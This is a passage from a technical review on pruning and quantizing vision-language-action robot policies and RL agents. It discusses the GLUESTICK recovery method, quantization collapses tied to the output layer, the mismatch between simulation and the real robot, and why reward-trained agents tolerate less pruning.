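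In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some graphics processors can run faster, and did not retrain the models. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 85.2% success on the Spatial tasks to zero. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 33.4% to 46.4% with magnitude pruning and to 51.6% with Wanda, which also considers the size of each weight's input. The definition of unsafe is strict and includes episodes in which a joint comes very close to its limit or an object moves faster than 1 metre per second. NaVILA, a navigation model, fell from 43% success to zero, and its collision rate rose from 23% to 46% with Wanda and to 100% with magnitude pruning.

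Their recovery method, GLUESTICK, adds back a compact approximation of what pruning removed. It subtracts the pruned weight matrix from the original and keeps only the r strongest components of the difference, stored as two narrow matrices A and B. The layer then computes

output = W_pruned · x + A · (Bᵀ · x)

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and r = 500, A and B together hold about 4.1 million numbers, a quarter as many as the original layer. Computing A and B requires the original weights but no training.

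When Jabbour and colleagues pruned only the language layers, the GLUESTICK correction raised OpenVLA's success on the Spatial tasks from 31.2% to 60.2%. The corrected model used 12.0 GB of memory, compared with 10.6 GB for the pruned model without the correction and 16.1 GB for the unpruned model. Averaged over two models and all four groups of tasks, GLUESTICK raised success from 17.5% to 40.4%, still far below the unpruned models' 76%. The paper describes a more than tenfold recovery, but that figure appears to use a baseline with additional layers pruned. Pruning alone increased the share of unsafe episodes by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points with GLUESTICK. On a real humanoid robot with ten trials per version, pruning reduced success from 90% to zero and made 90% of episodes unsafe. With GLUESTICK, success was 60% and no episode was unsafe.

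Jabbour and colleagues also pruned Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images and does not control anything. Its score measures how closely its answers about documents match the correct text.

| Sparsity | OpenVLA success | OpenVLA with GLUESTICK | Qwen2-VL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.2% | – | 93.9 |
| 30% | 80.8% | 85.8% | 93.4 |
| 50% | 31.8% | 60.2% | 88.2 |
| 70% | 1.2% | 24.6% | 21.3 |

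At 50% sparsity, Qwen2-VL kept 94% of its score, but OpenVLA kept only 37% of its success rate. Errors that accumulate over an episode could produce such a gap. If pruning added a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake to each of 100 decisions, about 37% of the otherwise successful episodes would still succeed.

Jabbour and colleagues give a different explanation. They found that training a language model to control a robot spreads information more evenly across the directions of its weight matrices, so removing small weights discards more of it. Pruning also did the most harm in the layers where this spread had changed most. Both explanations could be true. The comparison does not isolate the effect of closed-loop control, because the two models have different weights and only one of the scores gives partial credit.

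Lack of capacity is a less likely explanation for such collapses. In *AutoPruner* (2026), a relative of OpenVLA succeeded in 96.5% of episodes on the Object tasks after 28 of its 32 language layers were removed and it was retrained. In *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (2026), removing 63% of the same model's language parameters cut success on the Long tasks from 93.2% to 0.8%. Training the pruned model to reproduce the original's internal activations on stored data closed most of the gap, so the remaining weights could evidently still support the tasks but needed adjusting.

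Success before retraining is also a poor guide to success afterwards. In one *AutoPruner* comparison, two ways of deleting eight layers gave 85.8% and 13.8% success before retraining, but the second did better after it. An engineer who plans to retrain should therefore compare pruned versions after at least brief retraining.

### Quantized robot policies

Reducing weights to 8 bits barely lowered success rates. In Jabbour and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 85.2% to 84.8%. *VLAQuantBench* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested four other VLA models on all four groups of tasks, and 8-bit weights never lowered success by more than 1.5 points. Adding 8-bit activations lowered success by at most 3.5 points for three of the models, but the success rate of the fourth, OpenVLA-OFT, collapsed.

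| Tasks | Original | 8-bit weights | 8-bit weights and activations | Same, except the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 100.0% | 99.5% | 36.0% | 99.0% |
| Object | 97.5% | 98.0% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Goal | 96.0% | 97.5% | 13.0% | 97.5% |
| Long | 92.5% | 93.5% | 64.0% | 93.5% |

The output layer has only 28,672 of the model's 7.4 billion parameters, but with 3-bit weights, leaving it unquantized raised success on the Long tasks from 8.0% to 93.5%. In Kresse and Lampert's small policies, output precision mattered least. Those policies were trained with rounding, which may explain the difference, but another VLA model, π0.5, tolerated a 4-bit output layer without such training. The sensitive layer therefore has to be identified separately for each network.

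Testing layers separately can give misleading results in that search. With 4-bit weights and activations, quantizing one group of layers in π0.5 lowered the success rate by 1 percentage point and quantizing another lowered it by 5.5, but quantizing both lowered it by 97.5. Quantizing still more layers then raised success from 7.0% to 70.5%. Calibrating on two episodes restored the two-group version's success rate to 97.5%, but the same method lowered that of a related model, π0, from 61.0% to 10.5%.

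To test whether the closed loop caused these collapses, Xu and colleagues gave the quantized versions identical recorded observations. The error from quantizing both groups was typically 2.9 times the sum of the separate errors, and quantizing the additional layers reduced the error on 217 of 219 action sequences. The unusual pattern therefore appeared even when actions could not affect later observations. But the recordings came from the full-precision policy, so they do not show how much the closed loop added.

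Results in simulation did not reliably predict results on the physical robot. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, π0.5 succeeded at least 96.5% of the time in simulation, but only 22% and 32% of the time on two real tasks. OpenVLA-OFT performed very badly in simulation with 8-bit activations, but succeeded 86% and 70% of the time with them on the real tasks. The real tasks used separately trained versions of the models, so the move to hardware may not be the cause. Even so, an acceptance test clearly has to use the exact version that will be deployed.

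*QuantVLA* (2026) keeps certain attention layers in floating point. Hyun, Min and colleagues (2026) note that activation ranges vary with the intended motion, so *CHASE-VLA* adjusts the ranges using the actions the policy has just planned. A walking policy's activation ranges also change when it stumbles, which is a problem if its quantization ranges are static.

### The test set and the states a policy reaches

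A compressed policy soon receives different observations from the original because its actions affect what it observes next, whereas a compressed classifier can be tested on the same images as the original. Experiments have to measure how much this difference contributes to the loss in return.

Xu and colleagues' replay isolates the error in individual outputs. No experiment here isolates the second part, the extra loss from a compressed policy reaching different states. An engineer could run the compressed policy, record what the original would have done in each state, and measure how much the two disagree. The same measurement on the original's own episodes would provide a baseline. Higher disagreement in the compressed policy's episodes would suggest that it reaches states where compression does more harm. The theory that errors accumulate is well founded, but until someone runs such a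 test, we won't know how much of the measured losses it explains.

### Small networks

Avé and colleagues' distillation experiments on Breakout isolate network size, and the smallest students lost more from 8-bit rounding than larger ones. Small size can therefore make a policy more fragile, at least in this game.

OpenVLA has about 100,000 times as many weights as a Hopper policy, yet it lost most of its success at 50% sparsity, while Ivanov and colleagues' SAC policies kept their returns on Hopper at 99% sparsity. Size does not explain this difference. The SAC policies adapted during pruning and OpenVLA did not, so the pruning method may matter more.

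### Learning targets that move

The best evidence on reinforcement learning itself is Vischer and colleagues' earlier finding that agents trained by imitation tolerate more pruning than agents trained from rewards. They measured both by episode return, with 10 to 15 runs per task. Both therefore acted in a closed loop, so that can't explain the difference.

*RLx2* (2022) reports a similar result for TD3 on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Lottery tickets performed well when trained by imitation, but when trained from rewards they performed worse than sparse networks whose connections could change during training.

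Neither experiment isolates the effect of moving targets, because an agent that learns from rewards must also explore, its training data change as it improves, and rewards are a less direct signal than an expert's actions. Vischer and colleagues did not separate these influences. A sharper test would be to train two value networks on the same stored experience, one with the usual moving targets and one with fixed targets from a trained agent, and then prune both.

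The result is encouraging for anyone compressing a finished policy. If learning from rewards takes more weights than acting well, some weights become unnecessary once training ends, and distillation can transfer the policy to a smaller network.

### Returns that rise when capacity falls

In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, classifier accuracy fell with every increase in sparsity. Shen and colleagues' ResNet-50 gained 2 points on product photographs after losing a tenth of its weights, but that is only about six more correct images out of 280. Obando-Ceron and colleagues measured a much larger gain of 50% on Atari.

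Performance gains after quantization do not all have the same cause. Lam and colleagues rounded their Ms. Pac-Man policy after training, so its 41% gain cannot come from better learning. Quantizing more layers of π0.5 raised its success rate by reducing action error, but the rate stayed below the original model's.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues pruned during training, so pruning could have improved how their agents learned. It may help a network cope with moving targets, but this remains a conjecture because their comparisons with other treatments, such as resetting dormant neurons, did not identify a single cause. A direct test would be to prune the same networks on the same schedule while they imitate an expert. If their returns also rose, the gain would not require moving targets.
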